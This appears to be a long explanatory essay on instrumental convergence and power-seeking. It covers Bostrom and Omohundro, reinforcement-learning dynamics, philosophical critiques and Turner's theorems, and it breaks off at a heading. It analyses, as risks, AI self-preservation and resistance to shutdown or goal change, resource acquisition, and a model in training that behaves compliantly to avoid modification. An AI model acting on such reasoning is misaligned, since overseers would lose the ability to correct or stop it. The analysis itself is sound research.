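# Instrumental convergence and why useful instrumental goals persist in learning agents

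## What the thesis says and what learning adds to it

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals have reason to pursue many of the same means. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a company, a chess program or a robot. Almost any goal is easier to achieve if the agent stays in operation and has more resources, so an observer can predict some of an agent's conduct without knowing its ultimate goal. Researchers concerned about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) developed the thesis, mostly by asking what an ideally rational machine would do. Today's AI systems, though, get much of their behaviour from training that strengthens whatever has led to reward, whether or not anything in the system has reasoned about it. If a means leads to reward in many tasks, such training should strengthen it repeatedly, and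 it may then last.

The thesis rests on a distinction between two kinds of goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates it with Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. If she simply likes vegetables better, eating them is a final goal (many authors write "terminal goal"), something she pursues for its own sake. If she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health, eating them is an instrumental goal, something she pursues because it helps her achieve something else. She makes the same choice in both cases, but if the ice cream were as healthy as the vegetables, the Alice who cares about health would take the ice cream.

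A convergent instrumental goal helps with a wide range of final goals, as getting money does for most people, while some other instrumental goals serve only one.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The idea in its current form comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would model their own operation and improve themselves. They would clarify their goals, represent them as a utility function, which scores each outcome by how desirable it is, and protect that function from change. They would also protect themselves, gather resources and use them efficiently.

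Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a ten-minute version from March 2008, makes the point with a chess robot that has no built-in concern for its own existence. The robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it would score that future very low, and a capable enough robot would act to prevent it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reported that his nine-year-old nephew could follow this reasoning and explain it to friends, while "very smart people" kept disputing it.

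The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned the drives into a general thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argues that attaining several things would raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The thesis makes a claim about what is useful and a prediction about what agents will do. The prediction relies on agents recognising what is useful, an ability Bostrom expects to grow with intelligence. He also disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. People have no drive to file their tax returns, he pointed out, but filing them avoids trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want.

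Bostrom lists five convergent goals:

- Self-preservation. If a goal lies some way in the future, an agent can usually do more for it by still being around.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning that the agent keeps its present final goals. An agent that wants something else tomorrow will not work tomorrow for what it wants today. Bostrom considers this more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself and switch bodies. The argument covers final goals only, since an intelligent agent will routinely change its instrumental goals as it learns.
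- Cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information tend to improve decisions, though an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for more intelligence of its own.
- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values. The gains have to outweigh the cost of developing and learning the technology.
- Resource acquisition. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could spend further resources on checking, and checking again, that it has made 32, as long as it has nothing better to do with them.

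How strongly these reasons apply depends on the agent's goal and circumstances. Bostrom allows that an agent without easy ways to gather and use resources may find that getting more of them isn't worth the effort. The scope of the goal matters too. In response to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) comments that survival helps a coffee-fetching machine only until it has fetched the coffee. Goals that span years or the whole world give an agent stronger reasons to survive and gather resources.

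The thesis also predicts only broad classes of behavior, such as acquiring resources, and not an agent's particular plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, compare this to playing chess against a far stronger program, where the human player cannot predict the program's next move but can predict who will win. Some philosophers, including Gallow, doubt that agents with different goals share as many means as Bostrom supposes.

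### Foresight and reinforcement

Bostrom and Omohundro both have in mind an agent that works out what would help it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) describes this as the classical framing, in which instrumental goals appear as a structural property of optimisation, given enough capability and a wide range of final goals. But an agent can arrive at the same behaviour without foresight.

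A battery-powered warehouse robot that delivers parcels could come to recharge itself in two ways. One version has a model of its own workings, predicts that it will deliver nothing with a flat battery, and so drives to the charger. Another version has no model of batteries. It wandered during training, and the runs in which it happened to stop at the charger ended with more parcels delivered, so training made those stops more frequent. By the end, both robots charge themselves regularly, and someone watching them could not tell which was which.

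The two robots behave differently when circumstances change. If both get a permanent power supply, the robot that foresees consequences has no further reason to visit the charger and stops going, provided that it understands the change. The robot that only repeats what has worked keeps going until further training removes the habit, if it ever does. If a new danger threatens deliveries, such as a door that locks at night, the first robot can take precautions on the first evening, while the other must lose some parcels before it learns to.

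Real systems may combine learned habits with planning. Training can strengthen a way of thinking as well as a movement. If episodes in which a system reasoned "first secure more resources" went well, training makes that reasoning more common, and the system can then use it to plan for tasks it has never met. This combination is the most worrying case for people who study AI risk, because the reasoning would persist as a habit while the system adapted its plans to each new task.

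### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it leads to higher reward than usual. At each moment the agent is in some situation, called a state, and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually formalised as a probability for each available action in each state. Reward is a number that a scoring rule assigns to what happens, such as one point per parcel. An episode is one complete attempt at a task. After a batch of episodes, an update slightly changes the numbers inside the policy, making the actions from better episodes more probable and those from worse episodes less probable. The agent does not have to want reward, or even detect it, for reward to shape its behaviour, because reward is used to calculate the update.

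RL also distinguishes ends from means. Marklund and colleagues separate a state's reward from its value, which is the total reward an agent acting optimally can expect from that state onward. In these terms, an instrumental goal is a state with low reward but high value. For example, the warehouse robot earns no points for reaching the charger, but being there has high value because the robot can then go on to make deliveries.

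A designer who mistakes a means for an end can do serious damage, as Marklund and colleagues show with an environment of just three states. The agent spends most of its time in a neutral state that scores nothing. From there it can pass through an intermediate state, where it loses one point, to a goal worth a large number of points, *M*, after which it returns to the neutral state for a long wait. Suppose the designer credits the intermediate state with a twentieth of *M* because it leads to the goal. If the wait is long enough and *M* large enough, the policy that collects the most credit is to enter the intermediate state and stay there. Under the true scoring, the agent then loses a point at every step, which is the worst result possible in that environment. The confusion here is in the scoring rule, but a policy might also come to treat a means as an end under a correct rule, because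 the two went together throughout training.

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants and coding agents, are trained with RL late in their training process. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to imitate a large part of the web by predicting the next piece of text. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), it learns to imitate better material, including worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. In the RL stage, it attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or repairing a program, and a grader scores the results. Each attempt is an episode, and the actions are the pieces of text the model writes, including its reasoning and its commands to other software.

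The RL stage has grown greatly relative to pre-training. For DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, RL took about 5% as many hours of chip time as pre-training. For Beam, a model of October 2026, Lambert puts the figure above 170%. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) regard RL as the stage where convergent instrumental behaviour is likely to appear, since it is the first stage after pre-training that optimises behaviour directly against an objective. But human writing is full of people who save money, make backups and avoid dismissal, so a language model has already learned such strategies by imitation when RL starts and does not have to discover them by chance, as the warehouse robot did.

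### The argument in four steps

The thesis and the learning process together suggest a prediction about trained agents. It runs as follows:

1. Some means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, help with many different goals.
2. Training strengthens behaviour that brought a realised benefit, that is, extra reward that the agent actually received in training, as opposed to the use the behaviour could have had in principle.
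3. Training strengthens a means that is useful in many tasks more often than a trick that works in only one.
4. The means therefore persists and, over time, comes to dominate the agent's behaviour.

Ngo and colleagues come close to this argument. Their main heuristic is that, all else equal, a policy is more likely to learn a goal the more consistently that goal correlates with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training might consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring them. They add that goals learned this way overlap with Bostrom's list because what contributes to reward in many training tasks will tend to be useful after training, for much the same reasons. They offer human evolution as a parallel. Social approval correlated with reproductive success among our ancestors, and people came to want approval.

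Step 2 applies only to benefits that are realised during training. Omohundro's chess robot has a reason to guard its off switch, but a chess program whose training games nobody interrupts earns nothing extra by guarding one, so training does not strengthen the behaviour. Training can strengthen the pursuit of resources, because more time, money or computing power helps with many training tasks and the benefit arrives before the episode ends. Training may therefore strengthen fewer means than Bostrom lists, and which ones it strengthens will depend on the tasks.

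Counting tasks, as step 3 does, also leaves out how much a means helps in each task and whether the policy ever tries it. Suppose a model trains on a hundred kinds of task, and a habit of securing extra computing time helps in sixty of them while a trick that exploits a faulty grader works in one. Training has far more opportunities to strengthen the habit, but the trick may bring a much larger gain where it works, and neither brings any gain if the policy never tries it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more accurate forecasts of behaviour changes during RL when they combined how common a behaviour was after SFT with its advantage under the reward function. Varied tasks still favour generally useful means. Ngo and colleagues expect a wider range of tasks to break many accidental links between reward and features of particular environments, but the link between reward and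 resources could survive.

Step 4 contains three separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the others. The most modest is that a learned means persists as long as it still leads to reward. This follows almost directly from how RL works, provided that the policy does not discover a means that yields more reward. The warehouse robot keeps charging because charging still leads to deliveries.

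A stronger claim is that a means persists after it has stopped being useful, as when a robot with a permanent power supply keeps visiting its charger. Once training has ended, the policy is fixed and no update will correct it. If training continues and the visits reduce deliveries, updates should gradually make them rarer, but a useless habit that doesn't affect performance may stay indefinitely. What persists may also be only a habit rather than a goal. Ngo and colleagues count a policy as having a goal if it consistently selects behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured outcome. They note that on a strict reading of "consistently" only final goals qualify, because the policy must pursue the outcome even where it serves nothing else. A robot that rolls to the charger merely out of habit would not meet this definition. If it planned a new route when someone blocked the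 old one, despite having no need of power, it would meet the definition, and reaching the charger would have become a final goal.

The claim of dominance is that a learned goal governs a growing share of behaviour as training goes on. Because shares sum to one, a means can earn reward throughout training and still lose share to something that earns more. Simple mathematical models describe this competition. *Physics of RL* sorts a model's attempts by whether they show reward-seeking, which means choosing actions because of what the agent believes its grader will reward. It arrives at something like the replicator dynamics that biologists use to describe how a successful type spreads through a population. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer dynamics", in which an early lead tends to grow. Measurement has lagged behind these models. According to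 Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), qualitative arguments still dominate discussion of how the frequency of a trait, meaning any measurable feature of behaviour or reasoning, changes during RL. Testing the claim of dominance requires repeating the same measurement on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, because a test of the finished model alone can't show how shares changed.

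## Philosophical arguments for and against shared means

Bostrom and Omohundro give a separate argument for each convergent goal, and one of these arguments can fail while the others hold. All of them concern an agent that has some final goal, predicts the results of its actions reasonably well, and picks the action it expects to serve that goal best. For self-preservation the reasoning runs:

1. The outcome the agent wants has not yet come about.
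2. That outcome is more likely if the agent keeps operating.
3. Other things equal, a rational agent prefers whatever makes the outcome it wants more likely.
4. So, other things equal, the agent prefers to keep operating.

The second premise holds for many goals but not all. It fails if the agent's goal is its own shutdown, or if somebody else would finish the job just as well. Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that if a goal requires the agent to run for some time, it follows logically that an earlier shutdown makes the agent less successful.

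The reasoning for goal preservation is:

1. The agent's later actions will serve whatever goal it has at that time.
2. If its goal changes, those actions will therefore do less for its present goal.
3. The agent judges its options, including the option of letting its goal change, by its present goal.
4. So, other things equal, the agent avoids the change.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* contains a stronger version of this claim, that an agent devoted purely to maximising its utility function never takes an action it expects to alter that function. An example from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow shows that this is not always true. An agent wants only to press the left-hand of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one again. The agent can keep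 its original goal only by never pressing the left button, so it achieves that goal best by letting the goal change.

For resources, the argument needs a premise about cost:

1. Achieving the goal takes energy, materials, money or computing power.
2. With more of these, the agent could achieve more, or be more certain of success.
3. The gain is larger than the cost of getting them, including the time it takes and the risk of failure.
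4. So the agent tries to get more.

The third premise depends heavily on circumstances. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to build up resources first would delay the milk.

### Valuable means and pursued means

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow distinguishes Bostrom's claim that certain means are useful to agents from his prediction that agents will pursue them, and denies that the prediction follows from the claim. Gallow says that being a billionaire might well help him achieve his own ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth and would probably fail anyway. The common phrase that an AI "will be incentivised" to do something blurs this distinction. It can mean that succeeding would be useful to the AI or that trying would be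 rational, and only the second meaning lets us predict what the AI will do.

Some people have answered that a superintelligent agent could get resources with so few drawbacks that the difference would hardly matter. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes there are few is assuming something about the agent's desires. Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, rules out such assumptions. Gallow's reply is only partly convincing, because a more capable agent needs less time to get most things and fails less often, whatever it wants. But whether it minds spending the time it still needs depends on its desires.

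The word "power" causes a similar problem. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and at no cost, then every agent is better off with it, but Gallow remarks that every agent is also better off, in that sense, with cost-free birthday candles. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument is incomplete without an account of what it is to "promote" a goal, for instance by making its achievement more probable.

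### What random desires favour

Gallow then tests the second thesis directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what an observer who knows nothing about her desires could predict about her choices. He lists all the ways the world could turn out, which he calls worlds, and gives each world a number for how well it would satisfy her. One complete assignment of numbers is one set of desires that Sia could have. He draws the assignment at random under three conditions:

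- The observer expects the same average satisfaction from every world.
- Numbers above that average are as likely as numbers equally far below it.
- Learning how much Sia likes some worlds gives no information about how much she likes the others.

Sia then faces a decision and chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the worlds' numbers, each weighted by the probability of that world if she performs the act. Gallow is willing to call an act a convergent means, in a very weak sense, if Sia chooses it from *n* available acts with a probability above 1/*n*.

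If Sia has only two acts to choose from and nothing to decide afterwards, the method favours neither, even if one of them ends in her shutdown. For every set of desires that ranks the first act higher, there is an equally probable set that ranks the second higher by the same amount. Biases appear only when she has three or more options or when further choices follow, and Gallow finds three such biases.

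Sia is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected utility averages the ones she likes with the ones she dislikes, so it is usually middling. An act with one certain result has the value of a single world, which she may like or dislike a great deal, and an act needs an unusually high value to beat the others. Suppose the values of all worlds come from the same bell curve with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of act *A* then has standard deviation σ × √(Σ *P*(*W*)²), where *P*(*W*) is the probability of world *W* if Sia does *A*. This is σ for an act with one certain result and σ/2 for an act with four equally likely results. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses among three acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that, with three acts, she chooses each with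 a probability of at least 25%, as long as she can care about which act she performs as well as about its results.

The second bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and each day she can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If she waits on the first day, she can still have whichever of the other nine she likes best. If the values she places on the prizes all come from the same bell curve, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she waits nine times in ten. This assumes that she foresees what she will choose on later days. If she instead commits to a complete plan at the start, she still probably waits, because most of the available plans begin with waiting.

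The bias towards keeping her desires works similarly. Suppose Sia will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make her choose *a*. She gets whichever option she now prefers if she keeps her desires, and *a* if she changes them. She may also care about the change itself, in which case *a* with her old desires and *a* with new ones count as different worlds. Keeping her desires still gives her the better of two random values, while changing them gives her only one. If all three values come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, though he does not claim that every decision has this bias.

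He does not recover the other four items, which are survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. The preference for predictable results may even count against enhancement and technology, since Sia can't easily foresee what she would do with a better mind or what a new invention would lead to.

Gallow argues that the bias towards later choices doesn't always favour survival, even though a dead agent makes no choices. In a game of Russian roulette, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play a round that has a one in six chance of killing her. If she survives the round, she gets the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with playing than with the safe option, so, all else equal, random desires make her more likely to play. The bias favours acts that *might* lead to many further choices, even at some risk to her life. Gallow also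 warns against reading too much into any of the biases. People who pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are still very unlikely to pick 500,000,000.

Two features of the method limit what we can learn from it about step 1. The first is that it compares complete plans two at a time, which can hide a step that many of them share. Suppose ninety of a hundred possible plans begin with improving technology, and each plan is equally likely to be Sia's favourite. Comparing the plans in pairs would show no advantage for any of them, yet Sia would improve technology nine times in ten. Gallow addressed a version of this point when he answered critics of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*. He wrote that plans that involve gaining power are more likely to be chosen because they are more numerous, but less likely because they are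 less predictable, and that he did not know which effect would be stronger.

The other is the condition that Sia's liking for one world gives no clue to her liking for another, which hardly any familiar goal meets. Someone who wants paperclips and is pleased with a thousand of them will be at least as pleased with a thousand and one. Resources are useful largely because they let an agent get more of the same thing, and most of the desires in Gallow's collection are not desires for more of anything. His failure to derive a tendency to acquire resources is therefore weak evidence about the systems people build, which have to produce, deliver or find things. Gallow considers it a fair worry that training for a task makes a desire to do that task more likely than other desires, but he sets it aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms.

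Clark replies to Gallow that early shutdown harms a goal that takes time to achieve, regardless of how common such goals are among all possible goals. Clark concedes that this gives only the direction of the effect. Without knowing its size, we can say that an agent with such a goal has an incentive to avoid shutdown, but we cannot predict that it will act on that incentive.

### Whether a rational agent may drop its goal

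Goal preservation, which did best in Gallow's test, faces a different objection. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). Proponents of instrumental convergence rely only on means-rationality, because the thesis has to cover agents with any ends. But Southan and colleagues argue that abandoning a goal is not itself a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent has.

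One critic simplifies one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She knows she will lose this goal before the second day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. It is hard to say when she was irrational, because she worked on the goal while she had it and stopped only after she had lost it. This fits the view of many philosophers that a person can satisfy the demand to take the means to their ends by giving up the end. Someone who intends to run a marathon but never trains is being incoherent, but can fix that either by training or by giving up the marathon.

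The critic, commenting on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on the online forum LessWrong, argues that Marian makes her mistake when she decides not to press the button. At that point she still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting it. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They accept that it is normally irrational for an agent to deprive itself of a means it will need later, but they make an exception when the means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal by the time it fails to achieve it. The critic responds that it is irrational to neglect a necessary means, and that Marian does this while she still has the goal.

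The critic is right about Marian, because she wants a blue wall, and the wall will be the wrong colour whether or not she still cares. Other goals fit the argument of Southan and colleagues better. In another example from the same discussion, Ronya aims to eat cake whenever someone offers it, drops that goal on Monday night, and declines a slice on Tuesday. If she wanted cake only if she still felt like it, she has lost nothing by declining.

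Another participant in the discussion expressed the difference in symbols, where *V*₀ is the agent's present goal, written as a score for each state of the world, and *V*ₜ is its goal at time *t*. One kind of agent maximises the expected sum of *V*₀ over all future states, so it judges the whole future by its present goal. If this agent values paperclips and must choose between two actions that each produce ten today, it will refuse the one that also turns it into a maker of cakes, because it foresees fewer paperclips in the future. A second kind of agent maximises the expected sum of *V*ₜ, so it judges each moment by the goal it will have then. It has no reason to keep its present goal, and if it could rewrite itself, it would choose a goal that is very easy to satisfy.

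Southan replied that the paper has "a narrow target". It argues only that instrumental rationality by itself gives us no grounds to expect an AI to keep its goal. It does not predict that AI systems will change their goals, or deny that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. Step 1 of the argument about learning agents concerns only what is useful, so it still holds for goal preservation as well. The result is also consistent with Gallow's, because he assumes that Sia judges every future by her present desires. Whether an actual AI system does so depends on how its developers built and trained it.

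### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad is less concerned with whether power is useful than with how far agents would go to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal Realization: several things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
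- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Gallow's would-be billionaire gives up because the attempt demands too much, whereas Thorstad refrains because he has other final goals. For the same reason, Goal Pursuit does not lead to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Most people want to be paid every month, far fewer would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone tries to control the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems to states, which may seek power without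 destroying every competitor because they may also give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

Thorstad disputes the formal theorems about power-seeking, but the main informal argument he disputes is what he calls the argument from misalignment, which he finds in work by Joe Carlsmith, by Leonard Dung, and by Richard Ngo and Adam Bales. According to this argument, people will soon deploy many AI agents with goals people would not want them to have, and these agents would pursue some means to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but people would have no reason to fear it. The argument requires an agent that gives far too little weight to avoiding human disempowerment, or one that values some achievable goal enough to outweigh that concern.

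Thorstad accepts that training sometimes rewards the wrong thing and that learned goals can carry over badly to new situations. But he argues that none of the known examples comes close to the degree the argument requires, and that many involve very simple systems. Language models understand human morality much better than those systems do. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls "far from the best", to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the correct moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model knows those reasons, but much weaker evidence about what a model does in the middle of a long task when nobody has asked it a moral question.

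Carlsmith's argument, as Thorstad quotes it, is a good reply. It requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways, and that the problem then grows until humanity has lost control. This is a weaker claim than one about what a wide range of intelligent agents would do. Banks pay for vaults even though nearly all their customers share Thorstad's scruples about stealing. Those scruples are also final goals that he acquired through a human upbringing, whereas a developer has to produce something equivalent by training and then verify it. Ngo and Bales stress that verification is hard because the systems are difficult to interpret and one with bad goals might have an incentive to hide them. Thorstad grants that some misalignment will escape detection, but he and his opponents still disagree about how much could do so, and neither the bank example nor Carlsmith's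 premises can settle that.

Clark argues that an agent that really aims at human welfare has no reason to destroy humanity, but may have a reason to make people less likely to overrule it, for example by influencing those in charge or making itself indispensable. It could do this without hurting anyone, so scruples about harm would not remove the risk. Clark restricts the claim to agents that treat their goal as settled and see no value in correction. An agent that is unsure whether it has the right objective can have good reason to let people intervene.

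### Agents shaped by reward

Developers choose the tasks used to train an agent through reward, so Gallow's random draw of desires does not describe how such an agent acquires its behaviour. Training can therefore strengthen a habit of securing resources even though random desires show no general bias towards them. His point about the drawbacks of a means still applies, because reward reflects them as well as the benefits. A delivery robot that arrives late after spending an hour collecting spare batteries will score worse than one that goes straight to its destination, so training will make the collecting rarer.

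However, reward reflects only the harms that the scoring rule counts, which weakens Thorstad's objection to Goal Pursuit. Thorstad refrains from robbing banks because he cares about the people who would suffer. If an agent scored higher in training whenever it took someone else's property, and was not penalized for it, reward alone would reinforce the taking. Any restraint would have to come from penalties or from values the agent already had. A language model may have picked up such values in pre-training, and Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o is some evidence for that.

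The timing problem concerns what rationality requires, so it does not apply to an agent that merely repeats what has worked. But such an agent also has little reason to guard its goals. In ordinary training, updates change the policy whatever the agent does during an episode, and trying to protect its present goal earns no extra reward. The exception is a model that knows it is in training and works out that it can avoid modification by behaving as its trainers wish. This behaviour does earn reward, but the model has to reason its way to it first. Goal preservation thus gets very little support from reward alone, although Gallow's analysis supports it more strongly than any other of Bostrom's five items, while the reverse is true of acquiring resources.

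Thorstad's objection to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is stronger for learning agents. No training episode has ended with an AI system in control of the world, so no update has rewarded one for taking control. An agent that learned to seek extra memory or access to a second machine would have to generalise well beyond its training tasks, most likely by planning, to seek forms of power it never had in training.

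## Theorems about power and keeping options open

Before Gallow drew Sia's desires at random, computer scientists had applied a similar method to the kind of environment used in reinforcement learning and reached a bolder conclusion. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved that in many such environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay in operation and keep a range of options available. Researchers later tried to prove theorems that extend the result to trained agents.

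### Power as average achievable value

The theorem concerns a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice. The model has a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A reward function *R* gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one.

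Turner and colleagues fix the environment and vary the reward function. For each *R*, they work out the largest discounted total that any policy could collect from state *s* onward, written here as *V*(*s*, γ, *R*). They define the power of a state as the average of this quantity over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*, γ, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution *D*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't change that reward. The weights of all future steps, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step. Without this factor, the result would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

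Suppose every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever and receives its reward, which is 1/2 on average, so the state's power is 1/2. An agent at a junction can move to any of three end states and stay there. It picks the one with the highest reward, and the highest of three such numbers averages 3/4, so the junction's power is 3/4.

An action is power-seeking in this sense if it leads to states with more power than the alternative does. However, the measure depends on *D*. If *D* contains only reward functions that reward being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, so their main results compare each reward function with rearrangements of itself.

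### What "most reward functions" means

Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently or go on to a junction that leads to three other end states. It is patient enough that only the reward of its final state matters. Four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in six of these, and the agent does best by avoiding shutdown in the other 18. If the four rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution, all the orders are equally likely and ties have probability zero, so avoiding shutdown is best with probability 3/4.

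The set of all rearrangements of a reward function is its orbit. The general proof starts with a reward function that makes shutdown best and swaps the reward of shutdown with that of one of the three end states. This gives another reward function in the same orbit, under which that end state is best and the agent should avoid shutdown. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, because repeating the swap undoes it. Every orbit therefore contains at least as many reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown as favour shutdown.

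In a larger environment the swap works only under a symmetry condition. Turner and colleagues describe a policy by how often it visits each state, with later visits discounted. One action offers at least as many options as another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every option available after the second action into one available after the first. The two actions must also lead to parts of the environment that the agent cannot reach in any other way.

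"Most reward functions" thus means that in every orbit, counting each member once, at least as many members favour one action as favour the other. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, so the count does not predict what any actual developer's agent will do.

Exact symmetry is rare, but the best-known result requires less symmetry. For an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, only the states it finally settles in matter. Shutdown is only one such state, so if the agent can settle in several others, most reward functions favour one of those. In the video game Pac-Man, walking into a ghost on the left ends the game at once, while turning right leaves thousands of possible endings. Turning right is therefore optimal for most reward functions over the game's states, although hardly any of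 them resemble the real score.

The result depends largely on how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next state, and if the rewards of all states come from the same distribution, it is as likely to step into a small region as into a large one. The result also concerns where agents end up, not the route they take. A robot will tend not to stand forever in the middle of a room, for example, but it may well cross the middle on its way elsewhere. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. Measured power is an average over reward functions, so a few that gain enormously from a state can raise its measured power even though most would do better elsewhere.

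Resources matter most for learning agents, but the paper offers only a conjecture that patient optimal agents would accumulate them "to the detriment of any other agents". Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a theorem about resources, but it assumes a world divided into regions, with particular rules for how resources spent in one step produce more in the next.

### Dreamland

Thorstad tests the counting with a thought experiment. A designer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between these states but can never leave. If Dreamland has ten states and the three end states stay outside it, there are thirteen rewards, and the best of them lies outside Dreamland with a probability of 3/13, or about 23%. Agents that would have avoided shutdown 75% of the time now choose Dreamland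 about 77% of the time.

Thorstad argues that if defenders of the theorem accept this result, the danger is easy to remove, because developers need only build a Dreamland and teach their agents about it. Defenders could instead object that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the dreams are and value them all about equally. Thorstad has some sympathy with this objection, but anyone who makes it is no longer counting states, and so can't conclude much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

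If the agent values all ten dreams equally, Dreamland counts as one draw instead of ten, and the probability of staying out returns to 3/4. If the agent distinguishes two kinds of dream, the probability is 3/5. The environment is the same in every case, but the probability depends on which differences between states matter to the agent, and counting the states can't establish that.

A defender can reply by specifying the agent's goal. A delivery robot's reward, for example, depends on parcels. No parcels arrive in any part of Dreamland or after shutdown, while the number that arrive varies among the states the robot can reach by carrying on. The robot therefore avoids both Dreamland and shutdown, and adding a thousand more dreams would change nothing. This is a good answer for most of the goals that people give to machines. But it replaces the count with a premise about those goals, so it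 cannot support the kind of prediction that made the theorem attractive, one about agents whose goals are completely unknown.

The choice in the example is final, which also matters. If the agent could enter Dreamland tomorrow as easily as today, staying out for now would leave it with all thirteen states to choose from.

Thorstad has two further objections. One is that the theorems support the wrong premise. An agent's resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop a catastrophe the agent was already causing, but it gives no reason to think that agents will set out to cause one. Power, as the formula defines it, is the ability to achieve goals, so it is also useful to an agent that wants to save the whales.

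The other objection concerns the swaps. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A mathematician can exchange the two numbers, but that does not show that Thorstad could easily have grown up with the exchanged values. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but makes him no more likely to commit one. How easily an agent could have had different values depends on how it acquired the ones it has, and Turner and colleagues' model does not include learning. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) addresses a narrower problem of this kind, namely how fragile good behaviour is in an agent that does not resist shutdown.

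### From optimal policies to trained agents

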